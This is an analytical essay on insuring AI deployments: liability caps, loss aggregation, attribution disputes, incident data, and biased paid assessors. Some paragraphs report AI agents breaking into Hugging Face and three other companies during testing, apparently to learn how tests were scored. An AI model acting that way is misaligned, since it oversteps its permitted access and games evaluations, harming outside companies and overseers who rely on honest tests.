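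These rules would help a visitor injured by an AI-controlled warehouse robot. If the injury cost €300,000 and the robot's maker refused to hand over its logs, the maker could lose the case for not producing them. This gives manufacturers a strong reason to keep good records. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property and data, but not purely financial losses, so it would not help the travel agency or its customers.

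### Recovering the money from the provider

After paying a claim, an insurer can normally take over the policyholder's right to sue whoever caused the loss. This is called subrogation, and it matters a great deal in car insurance. The insurer gets only the rights its policyholder had, subject to any limits the policyholder agreed to.

Suppose the agency's insurer loses the argument over the exclusion and pays $790,000, even though investigators blamed the provider. The agency paid the provider $40,000 in fees over the past year, and their contract caps liability at twelve months of fees, as OpenAI's standard terms do. The insurer can therefore recover at most $40,000, about 5% of what it paid. If lawyers and technical experts cost $100,000, the insurer would lose $60,000 by suing, even if it were certain to win. In some American states, the agency could also claim the first $10,000 of any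 recovery to cover its deductible. The provider may owe nothing if the agency agreed in the contract that outputs can be wrong and that it must check them.

The insurer can't sue for a larger share of its losses when one fault affects many clients. If the same fault cost 1,000 of them $800,000 each, it could sue for $40 million against losses of $800 million. It should therefore price AI cover for deployers as if it will recover almost nothing from providers. CSIS describes the result as risk moving from vendors to deployers and from deployers to consumers. Consumers bear the loss when a deployer is uninsured and cannot pay.

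A cap binds only the parties to the contract. The injured warehouse visitor never agreed to one, and the EU directive bars companies from limiting their liability to victims by contract. The visitor might recover the full €300,000 from the maker of the robot or of a defective AI component. But if the robot's maker pays first, the cap may still limit what its insurer can recover from the component's supplier.

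Very large customers can sometimes negotiate higher caps. An insurer could offer a discount to those who do, but it should be small. Raising the travel agency's cap to $400,000 is worth up to $360,000 to the insurer, but only if the provider causes a loss that large and the insurer can prove it.

### One loss or a thousand

The 1,000 wrong promises could count as one loss or as 1,000, depending on the policy's aggregation clause, which specifies when the insurer will treat several losses as one. The table applies the travel agency's policy, with its $10,000 deductible and $1 million limit, to cheap and expensive errors.

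| Cost of each error | Total cost | Insurer pays if they are one loss | Insurer pays if they are 1,000 losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | $800,000 | $790,000 | $0 |
| $15,000 | $15 million | $1 million | $5 million |

The agency wants the errors counted as one loss when each costs little, so that it pays only one deductible, and as 1,000 losses when each costs a lot, so that the limit applies to each one separately. The insurer wants the opposite in both cases. Most policies also limit the total for the year, and a $2 million annual limit would reduce the $5 million to $2 million.

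The British bank TSB paid about £125 million to some 22,000 customers after its staff gave poor pensions advice. No customer received more than £35,000, and TSB's insurance had a deductible of £1 million per claim, so it could recover only by combining claims. The policy allowed this for claims that resulted from a "related series of acts or omissions", and TSB argued that a single failure to train its staff had caused them all. In *Lloyds TSB v Lloyds Bank Group Insurance* (2003), the House of Lords held that the relevant acts were the separate pieces of bad advice, so TSB could not combine the claims to exceed the deductible.

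An insurer could say the same of 1,000 wrong answers from one chatbot. The agency would have a better argument than TSB if a single faulty document produced them all, but the investigation linked only about 800 errors to the new fault. Treated as one loss, those errors total $640,000, of which the insurer pays $630,000. The 200 ordinary errors remain separate losses, each below the deductible.

Trout and colleagues mention the dispute over whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. The towers' insurers had agreed to pay about $3.5 billion per occurrence. In 2004 a jury found that the attacks were one occurrence for the insurers that had accepted a form combining losses from "one series of similar causes". A second jury found that they were two occurrences for nine other insurers, whose terms lacked that definition. Courts often decide such cases by looking at how close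 the losses were in time and place, which is little help when one model answers customers on five continents. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies specify which common factor makes separate losses count as one, for example by stating whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset are a single loss.

### Merck and the cost of a disputed attribution

The NotPetya attack of June 2017 led to an insurance dispute over the cause of a loss. The malware spread from Ukrainian accounting software and disabled tens of thousands of computers at the American drug company Merck, which put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Merck had property insurance against "all risks", but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action by a government. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia's military for the attack.

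Merck sued in 2018. A New Jersey trial court ruled for it in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court held that the exclusion required military action and did not apply to an attack that reached a drug company through accounting software. Because the judges based their decision on the exclusion's wording, they did not have to establish who had launched the attack. By then some insurers had settled, and about $700 million was still in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case.

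The final settlement came six and a half years after the attack. If Merck had waited that long for the whole $1.4 billion, the delay would have cost it about $455 million at 5% simple interest. Merck could survive such a delay, but a small firm that needed the payment to stay open might not.

Lloyd's responded by trying to settle the method of attribution in advance. Since 31 March 2023 it has required separate cyber policies in its market to exclude certain state-backed attacks and to specify how the parties will attribute an attack to a state. AI insurers could do something similar. The travel agency's policy might name a technical expert, give that expert 60 days to determine the cause, and treat the loss as caused by the agency's error if the evidence is inconclusive. The insurer would sometimes pay for a provider's fault, but it could charge for that risk, and the agency would have its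 money within months.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. The main question in the travel agency's case is easy to answer here, because OpenAI was both the provider and the deployer. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which classifies the companies involved in 1,901 AI incidents, treats a provider as the deployer when it tests its own model before release. An exclusion for a provider's faults would make no sense in OpenAI's own policy, because it would remove nearly all the cover.

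In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026), Freedman and Hadfield write that the public knows about the incident only because the companies chose to disclose it. They want licensed independent verifiers, a policy that Freedman's organisation, Fathom, promotes. They wrote in early August, and METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident later that month. It reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. Outsiders can therefore investigate such an incident, but Freedman and Hadfield are right that nothing guarantees they will.

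They describe a second case, in which Anthropic searched its records after OpenAI's announcement and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody had noticed at the time, so without the records there would have been no investigation. An insurer would still have to decide how much of the loss to attribute to the model, to Anthropic's supervision and to the contractor, whose own insurer might have to contribute.

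A company in Hugging Face's position would normally claim on its cyber policy for the cost of responding to an intrusion. Its insurer could then try to recover the money from OpenAI, and would have a better chance than the travel agency's insurer if no contract between the two companies capped liability for this kind of harm. OpenAI would claim on its own liability insurance, where the cause of the attack matters again. California claims that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). That allegation strengthens the case against OpenAI but could also make it harder for OpenAI to claim on its policy, because policies that cover accidents may not cover harm that a company should have expected, as Meta found in Delaware.

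### From an attributed loss to the next premium

An insurer that knows only that the travel agency lost $800,000 would raise the agency's premium. If the insurer also knows that an outdated document caused 800 of the 1,000 errors, and that the agency now checks its documents every week, it can base next year's premium on the other 200. It would then use an error rate close to 1% instead of the 5% in the claims. The insurer might also ask all its other clients how they keep their documents up to date.

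If a provider's update caused the loss, the insurer should raise the accumulation loading for every client that uses the model. It also has to count losses by cause. Suppose 500 clients have 40 losses in a year, 30 from separate mistakes of their own and 10 from one faulty update. The 30 are good evidence that a client has about a 6% annual chance of causing its own loss. The other 10 count as only one observation for estimating how often a provider fails. An insurer that counts them as ten observations will be much too confident about the frequency of faulty updates, and one that pools all 40 losses without separating them by cause will overestimate how independent its losses are.

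Claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, and by then the model may no longer be in use. Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to pass on an investigation's findings before the claim is settled. Armilla, which sells AI cover, says it also uses trends in lawsuits, regulation and contracts, because claims history is "inherently backward-looking". Lawsuits also concern past events, but a newly filed one is more recent than a settled claim.

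### What 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits contain

Insurers with few claims of their own can turn to public records. On 16 September 2026, the research organisation RAND published *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, by Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026), published on 1 October, describes the study as covering 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) gives the main figures.

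| Record | Total | Largest group | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, generative AI | 713 incidents | 599 (84%) involve misinformation or deepfakes | 114 |
| Database of AI Litigation, generative AI | 249 lawsuits | 150 (60%) concern intellectual property or improper training | 99 |

Most of the incidents involve false or manipulated content, and most of the lawsuits accuse developers of misusing material to build their models. Neither kind of case resembles the travel agency's loss. Sellers points out that ordinary deployers barely appear in the data. They may still have losses, since a firm that quietly refunds its customers produces neither a news story nor a lawsuit. Insurers' own files have a similar gap. In the report that Hinton describes, Allianz writes that AI losses are hard to attribute and often end up as cyber, directors' and officers' or product liability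 claims, and that most insurers are not yet set up to track them.

*Visible to the Court* (2026) found that recorded AI incidents involve a different mix of harms from American federal court opinions. Failures and limitations of AI systems make up 26% of the incidents but have no clear counterpart among the opinions, while discrimination and unequal performance account for 15% of incidents and under 5% of opinions. An insurer that estimated claims from incidents would therefore get the wrong mix, and one that used court opinions would miss cases that settled early. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) found that most incidents harmed people who had never used the system. If that holds for insured firms, many claims will come from people who are not bound by the system's terms of service.

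The totals also vary by source. Gallagher Re's report, written with Testudo and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, counts more than 700 American lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, nearly three times as many as RAND examined. The widely quoted 978% rise began from a small number, since cumulative growth of that size to just over 700 implies a start of roughly 65. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise in reported incidents from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Insurers can't convert these counts into a frequency without knowing how much AI use and press attention grew over the same period.

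Even the deployer's identity can be uncertain. Under the coding rules of *Whose Risks Count?*, researchers must work out each company's role from news articles, because the databases define "deployer" and "developer" differently. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* uses an AI model to read voluntary incident reports and warns of sampling bias. It rates severity on five levels, from negligible to catastrophic, rather than in the dollar amounts an insurer needs.

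### A shared incident database

Pooling claims would help with the shortage of data. If an insurer expects two losses a year, the actual number will typically differ from that by about 70% through chance alone, but for twenty such insurers combined the figure is about 16%. Trout and colleagues want insurers to build a shared database that records the model and version, the kind of harm, the estimated loss, the root causes and any forensic evidence. The travel agency's insurer could then check whether other firms using the same model had trouble in the same week. That would be better evidence of a provider's fault than any number of reruns.

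Medicine and aviation offer good precedents for collecting incident data. Anaesthetists' insurers pooled malpractice claims in the Closed Claims Project, which Trout and colleagues credit with helping to sharply reduce deaths. In aviation, pilots and others report problems confidentially to a system run by NASA, which also collects near misses. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* would include near misses too, since it defines an incident to include events that could have caused harm. CSIS recommends a two-track database at NIST, modelled on the aviation system, and calls it the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend.

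The main obstacle to pooling claims data is that insurers dislike giving rivals information that might help them set prices. An exemption in American competition law already lets them pool it. Trout and colleagues respond that AI changes so fast that private data will soon lose its value. Shared data would lose its value just as quickly, so a better argument for sharing is that some findings last longer than error rates. The travel agency's 5% error rate would be little help in predicting how next year's model performs, but a lesson about outdated documents or missing refund alerts would still apply.

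Firms have reason to keep quiet about what went wrong, since a frank account can become evidence in a lawsuit. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders conceal damaging findings, and conclude that voluntary reporting will not be enough. They want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents and to offer an anonymous reporting system for less severe ones. The EU's AI Act already requires reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, but these go to the authorities, so insurers will see little of them unless regulators publish them.

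## Assessors paid by the firms they assess

A firm that wants to keep its incidents quiet also wants to avoid a bad assessment, and it is usually the assessor's customer. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the same arrangement in financial accounting, food safety and environmental certification, where the audited firm chooses the auditor, pays it and receives its report. Critics mostly object to the payment, but the firm can also influence the findings in other ways, some of which may matter more.

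### How a firm can influence the findings

| What the firm does | How this can make the findings more favourable |
|---|---|
| Chooses the assessor | It can hire the one known for the easiest test |
| Pays the fee | It can offer too little to cover proper testing |
| Controls access | It can show the assessor its best agent, or hide a risky tool |
| Decides whether to release the report | It can bury a bad report and commission another |
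| Offers repeat work | An assessor who wants next year's contract has something to lose |
| Buys advice from the same company | The assessor risks a larger contract, and may have to criticise a colleague's work |

A firm can get a misleading result even from honest assessors if it chooses which reports to release. Suppose a careless firm has a 20% chance of passing a fair test. If it commissions three separate assessments and shows its insurer only the best one, it has a 49% chance of showing a pass. Limiting what assessors can examine can have a similar effect. An assessor who tests a chatbot without seeing the tool it uses to issue refunds can write an accurate report that misses the largest risk.

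Repeat work and advice are different because they give the assessor a reason to be lenient. An assessor who has found a problem can report it or play it down. If only money matters, playing it down pays when

a × V > q × C

where a is how much a lenient report raises the chance of keeping the client, V is the profit the assessor expects from that client's future business, q is the chance of being caught, and C is what being caught would cost.

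Suppose an assessor makes a $10,000 profit on each $40,000 assessment, and the client will need five more, one a year. A harsh report would cut the chance of keeping the client from 90% to 50%, so leniency is worth 0.4 × $50,000, or $20,000. If getting caught would cost the assessor $1 million in damages and lost clients, leniency pays when the chance of getting caught is below 2%. If the assessor's company also earns $20,000 a year advising the client, leniency is worth 0.4 × $150,000, or $60,000, and pays when that chance is below 6%.

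The fee for the current assessment does not appear in the formula, because the client owes it regardless of the result. The temptation to be lenient comes from future work that depends on the result. If someone else assigned assessors to firms, *a* would be zero, and the assessor would gain nothing from leniency unless the firm paid a bribe. If the firm can choose among many assessors, *a* is probably high.

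Auditors' bias may not be the calculated decision that the formula assumes. Duflo and colleagues cite psychologists who argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Such auditors would not think they were cheating, so heavier penalties would change their behaviour less than the formula predicts.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to commission yearly audits. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The rules already stopped an audit firm from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could bar auditors who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees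 (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment covering 473 plants. They randomly selected about half of them and made four changes there:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
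- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Staff from engineering colleges measured the same pollutants again for a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees depending on how closely their readings matched these checks.

At the plants that kept the old system, auditors reported 93% of readings for airborne particles as within the legal limit, but independent checks found that only 41% were. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant, hiding about two thirds of the violations.

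The four changes reduced false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from picking better auditors. Pollution also fell, mostly at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties if auditors told the truth.

In the earlier pool of 500 careful and 500 careless firms, false reports on this scale would let two thirds of the careless firms pass, raising the average expected loss of the firms that passed from $1,000 to $2,600. Cutting the false passes by 80% would reduce that average to about $1,470.

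The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the treatment group got all of them. There were too few plants to test each change separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubted that some of the changes would work alone. Without checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor with a reputation for leniency would still get more business, even with checks. And if auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of the measurements.

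Two other results suggest that checks and rewards for accuracy both helped. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. This comparison was not randomised, so it relies on assumptions about how pollution would have changed anyway. Tentative evidence also suggests that auditors became more accurate at plants that still chose and paid them after someone had recently rechecked their work. An AI scheme that copied only the central fund therefore could not count on anything like an 80% improvement.

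### When bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds. S&P charged investors until July 1974, when it also began charging issuers. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P made this change and no different afterwards.

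Jiang and colleagues studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978 and estimated that S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. The increase lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with lower credit quality or those likely to bring in higher fees. The formula predicts this, since large clients are worth more to the agency and weak ones have more reason to shop around.

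Another explanation is that companies share more private information with an agency they have hired, so it can rate them more accurately. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies started charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. Companies they were more optimistic about also tended to earn higher profits later. S&P's earlier ratings may not have been neutral either, since *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) found that investors' preferences can bias the ratings they pay for.

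Both explanations could be right, because an agency can learn more about all its clients and still favour the most profitable ones. The evidence on defaults is more useful to an insurer, because it compares the ratings with what happened afterwards. A higher score is a problem only if the system then fails more often than the score implied. An AI assessor hired by the deployer may get access that an outsider would not, and a report based on full access could be more accurate than an impartial guess, even if the report is slightly biased.

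### Who paid for factory audits

Payment alone may have a fairly small effect. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied 16,795 audits of working conditions in 5,819 factories that supply international brands. The data covered 66 countries and came from one of the world's largest auditing companies. Using repeated audits of the same factories, they estimated that auditors reported 8% fewer violations (5.9 instead of 6.5) when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did.

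The brand nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Interviewees told Short and colleagues that a factory's record did not affect who paid. Many factories therefore paid for an auditor they had probably not chosen, which may be why the effect was so much smaller than in Gujarat. But nobody went back to count the true violations. Auditors may have missed some when the factory paid, or recorded doubtful ones when the brand paid.

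The makeup of the audit team affected how many violations were reported about as much as who paid for the audit. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, and mixed teams of men and women reported 7% more than all-male teams. Auditors with more training also reported more. An insurer that considered only who paid would miss these differences between assessors.

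If every assessor reported an error rate 8% too low, the $150,000 premium in the earlier example would fall to $138,000, but the insurer could correct this by dividing each reported rate by 0.92. The bond ratings suggest that the bias could instead vary between clients. If assessors favour the clients that pay them most or have the most to hide, no single correction will work for every client, and the insurer will undercharge some of the riskiest ones.

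### Emissions tests and competition

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test, usually at a private garage, and fixes the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million of these tests from 2007 to 2010. Garages earn far more from repairs than from tests. A 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, needed an estimated $2,200 of service and repairs a year, and garages typically keep about half of that as gross profit. An owner whose car failed was 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

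Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 7% of cars fail, garages let through about one in 100 of the cars that should have failed for each additional competitor. Bennett and colleagues had to infer cheating from pass rates, but the pattern supports their interpretation. Competition raised pass rates mainly for older cars, whose tests are easier to manipulate, and had no such effect at garages that tested only their own fleets. The effect was stronger at new garages, which still had to win customers.

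Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used more than 15 million vehicle inspections in Chile to measure what happened when the government let a new competitor into a local market. The pass rate for emissions at existing stations rose from 90% to about 95%, so they failed about half as many cars. This effect is much larger than one in 100, and it was largest when the new competitor ended a monopoly.

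Barahona and colleagues argue that competition had already made many garages lenient in places like New York, so one more competitor changed little. When they applied the New York method to Santiago, where many stations compete, they found almost no effect, despite clear evidence of false readings there. The small effect in New York is therefore weak evidence that its garages were honest.

This matters for proposals to have governments license independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that would check whether AI systems meet set safety outcomes. Supporters expect competition between IVOs to raise their standards. But AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that favours mandatory insurance instead, points out that developers would typically choose and pay the IVOs. If AI developers behave like Chilean drivers, standards could fall sharply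 as soon as a second IVO opens.

### Whether reputation keeps assessors honest

The usual reply is that an assessor known for false reports would soon find no buyers for them. In the formula, a valuable reputation raises C, the cost of being caught. Cole and Cooley argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation makes credit ratings reflect sound judgments even when issuers pay. A related paper, *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, attributes distorted ratings less to who pays than to regulators' reliance on ratings.

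How much these payments bias assessors depends on whose opinion brings them business. The regulator in Gujarat thought the audits were unreliable and barely reviewed them, so auditors gained little from a reputation for accuracy but could win customers with a reputation for leniency. Stations in Chile began passing more cars at least six months before a new competitor opened, apparently to become known for easy passes. The evidence of bias is weaker in the other two cases. S&P still needed investors to believe its ratings after issuers began to pay, and the brands that bought from the factories had their own reputations to protect. These four cases suggest, but do not prove, that insurers could make accuracy more valuable to assessors by reading the reports and rejecting assessors with poor records, and less valuable by accepting any certificate.

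Assessors with a reputation to protect can still get it wrong, even when buyers care about accuracy. Short and colleagues describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected labour standard. Weeks later a fire killed hundreds of workers, some trapped by locked emergency exits.

Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009), in *Rating the raters*, formally modelled the reputation argument after the subprime crisis and found that it works only under certain conditions. Even in the simple formula, reputation fails to deter leniency when one client is worth enough to the assessor. Suppose a client's future business is worth $5 million to the assessor, while a ruined reputation would cost it $1 million. With *a* still at 0.4, leniency is worth $2 million, so it pays even if the assessor is certain to be caught. An assessor that specialises in the leading AI developers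 has few possible clients and could easily depend this heavily on one of them.

The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, defends the issuer-pays system by noting that bonds with lower ratings did default more often, even among mortgage securities in the 2008–2009 crisis. This shows that the rating agencies ranked those securities in roughly the right order, but an insurer also needs accurate estimates of how large each risk is. If an assessor reports half the true error rate for every client, it will rank the clients perfectly, but every premium based on those rates will be half what it should be.

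Liability could also discipline assessors, but someone has to show that the report was wrong, which is harder when the client is small. Suppose an assessor reports one costly error in 20,000 conversations when the true rate is twice that. A client with 200,000 conversations a year would have about 20 errors instead of 10. If the report were accurate, 20 or more would occur in only about one year out of 300. A client with 20,000 conversations would have about two errors instead of one, and even if the report were accurate, two or more would occur in about one year out of four. An insurer could hardly win a lawsuit by pointing to two errors, so assessors can be more lenient with small clients at little risk.

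Enforcement did not solve the problem in either vehicle-testing market. In 2010 New York's regulator carried out nearly 7,000 checks on garages. Those checks and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. Stations in Chile can lose their right to operate, and Barahona and colleagues describe enforcement there as already intensive.

A small assessor also cannot lose more than it owns. If it has $100,000, the threat of a $1 million judgment deters it no more than a $100,000 one would. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends requiring assessors to carry professional indemnity insurance, but only once the insurance market is mature enough to offer it. This insurance would help injured clients recover their money, but it could make the assessor less careful unless its own insurer examined its work.

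### Money and access at AI evaluators

METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, states that it has not accepted funding from AI companies, the most obvious way for them to influence its work. Its money comes from foundations, individual donors and the UK's AI Security Institute, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. This rule is stricter than the position its founder, Barnes, took in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes*, an undated post. Barnes was open to such gifts if they came from people below senior level and made up less than half of METR's funding.

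METR does accept what it calls "significant free tokens", meaning free use of AI models that companies normally charge for. Barnes acknowledges that this creates a conflicting incentive. Several companies provide free access for general research as well as for evaluations of their models. METR could pay the normal price for some of this access, but only the developer can give it access to an unreleased model. Barnes also says that high pay at AI companies makes it harder for METR to recruit. That pay could create another conflict if an evaluator's staff hope to work for one of those companies later.

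For METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review non-public evidence. Each company received a private report and could decide which non-public evidence METR could publish, but had no editorial control. The companies paid METR nothing, but they influenced what it could see and what its readers could learn. In the formula, V would be the value to METR of being invited back.

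Underwriters and other readers can judge such conflicts better from a dollar amount than from the word "significant". Epoch AI, a research group that also tests AI models, lists every donation of $70,000 or more on its *Support us* page. In 2026 the grant-maker Coefficient Giving gave it $600,000 for computing in July and $22.7 million in October. Grants for computing can reduce an evaluator's dependence on free access from AI companies. Organisations can also put a value on free access. On its *Financial Transparency* page, MATS, a research organisation that is not an assessor, values its donated access to OpenAI's products at $120,000.

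Assessors themselves acknowledge that developers have a lot of influence over audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that developers usually grant access to non-public information under individual contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. The lead author works at AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits, and the other authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and Fathom. These organisations have an interest in more auditing, but little reason to exaggerate developers' control over existing audits, except perhaps to argue for better access. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for assessors to disclose their financial relationships and for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the audited company.

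Commercial assessors can face several of these conflicts at once. AIUC tests agents for AIUC-1 certificates after helping to improve them. Its clients choose which agent to submit, and AIUC wants to keep those clients. Its insurance business also gives it a stake in claims. Most AI policies cover deployers, while METR mainly examines developers' models. An underwriter pricing cover for a customer-service agent is therefore more likely to get a report from an assessor that the applicant hired than from one that refuses AI companies' money.

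### Whether AI assessors' findings are biased

No study seems to have compared AI assessors' findings by who paid the assessor, as Short and colleagues did for factories, or rechecked a random sample of the findings, as in Gujarat. Without such studies, nobody can say whether AI assessors report problems accurately, understate them by 8% or hide two thirds of them.

Published reports are weak evidence of whether an assessor is independent. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack shows that an evaluator which depends on companies for access can still publish findings they may dislike. But OpenAI had already disclosed the incident, and outsiders can't see what an evaluator left out of a report. ElevenLabs has not published how many certification tests its agents failed, but the tests could still have been strict, since the omission could reflect the company's choice of what to publish.

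Bias could also make AI look more dangerous than it is. A charity that raises money by warning about AI may find it easier to attract donors with alarming results. An insurer that relied on those results would charge too much. A charity that refuses money from AI companies still has this incentive, and a list of its donors helps readers judge how strong the incentive might be.

AI tests are easier to repeat than factory inspections, so researchers could measure the bias directly. They could have one assessor hired by the deployer and another hired by someone else test the same version of an agent. Suppose the agent gives wrong answers to 5% of questions and the deployer's assessor reports 4%. Each assessor would need to ask about 6,700 questions to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. If the deployer's assessor reported 4.6%, understating the error rate by 8%, each would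 need about 45,000. An insurer could spread the 45,000 over 50 clients, so that each assessor asked 900 questions per client. The two tests would have to take place close together, because a model provider could release an update within ten days, the typical gap between an auditor's visit and the recheck in Gujarat.

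## Assessors paid or owned by insurers

An assessor hired by the insurer works for a customer that loses money when the findings are wrong. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, makes this the centre of the case for mandatory insurance in AI Frontiers. An insurer that charges a client too little pays for the mistake in claims, and one that charges too much loses the client. Its money stays at risk until the policy ends, so it also has a reason to keep monitoring the client and to demand repairs. (Weil is a co-author of the AIUC-led report by Trout and colleagues.)

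In the earlier pool of 1,000 firms, an insurer that trusted the lenient assessor's certificates would lose about $1 million a year. It should therefore be willing to pay up to $1,000 per applicant for an assessor who sorts them correctly, while a careless firm would pay to avoid that assessor.

### How UL and the crash-test institute were funded

Supporters of insurer-backed assessment often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894, when electricity was a new cause of fires in the buildings they covered. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, the same arrangement that caused trouble in Gujarat. Weil thinks the arrangement still works for UL because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, and they want rigorous tests. AI can harm people who never chose to use it, so Weil expects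 customers to put less pressure on AI companies to test rigorously.

That explanation is incomplete, because a faulty appliance can also burn down the house next door. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, uses fire as an example of a harm that owners take too little care to prevent, since neighbours bear part of it. UL may also still benefit from the reputation it earned when insurers depended on its results. If so, its success under manufacturer funding is weak evidence of how a new AI assessor would perform if it were funded the same way from the start.

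Car insurers still fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Insurers have also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Trout writes that such efforts contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. Much of that fall came before insurers rated any cars, and roads and medicine also improved, so the figure does not show how much insurers contributed.

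UL and IIHS are weaker precedents for AI insurance than they first appear, because the companies whose products they assessed were not the insurers' customers. Fire insurers sold policies to building owners and tested equipment from manufacturers, while car insurers sell policies to drivers and rate cars from carmakers. Neither would lose a client by giving a product a bad result. An AI insurer that gives an applicant's chatbot a bad result may lose the applicant.

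Boiler insurance is a closer comparison, because insurers inspected equipment that their own policyholders used. Weil mentions it, along with aviation insurers' requirements for aircraft and pilots, but gives no figures on how well either worked. For AI, the nearest equivalent of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety would be a body that many insurers fund jointly to test the models their clients rent. Trout and colleagues recommend a research body of this kind. It could publish a harsh report on a model without any deployer's insurer losing a sale.

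### Harm that the insurer does not pay for

An insurer wants accurate findings only about losses it might have to pay. Suppose its policy has a $50 million limit, and the client's AI has a 10% annual chance of causing a $10 million loss and a 1% chance of causing a $1 billion loss. The larger loss accounts for $10 million a year of expected harm and the smaller one for $1 million. But because of the limit, the insurer expects to pay only $500,000 a year for the larger loss, compared with $1 million for the smaller one. It therefore has more reason to investigate the smaller loss.

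The insurer also gains nothing from learning how far a loss could exceed the policy limit. A safeguard that reduced the $1 billion loss to $100 million would prevent $9 million of expected harm a year but save the insurer nothing. An assessor working only for that insurer would have no reason to recommend the safeguard.

Weil accepts that premiums are unlikely to reflect extreme risks, because an insurer that would go bankrupt in a catastrophe has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil proposes making insurers disclose their risk assessments, holding them liable for false ones, and keeping public oversight of the risks that premiums leave out. Weil also argues that precautions against smaller and extreme risks overlap. Better containment would have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face and would also help in a much worse case. This is a good argument that insurers have an interest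 in security, but it does not apply to every danger. An insurer of customer-service agents has no financial reason to test whether the underlying model could help someone make a biological weapon.

Exclusions similarly narrow what the insurer wants to assess. If a policy excludes faults in the provider's model, as Trout and colleagues recommend for now, the insurer has little reason to pay for tests of that model. The client may then mistake a favourable report on its own software for an assessment of the whole system.

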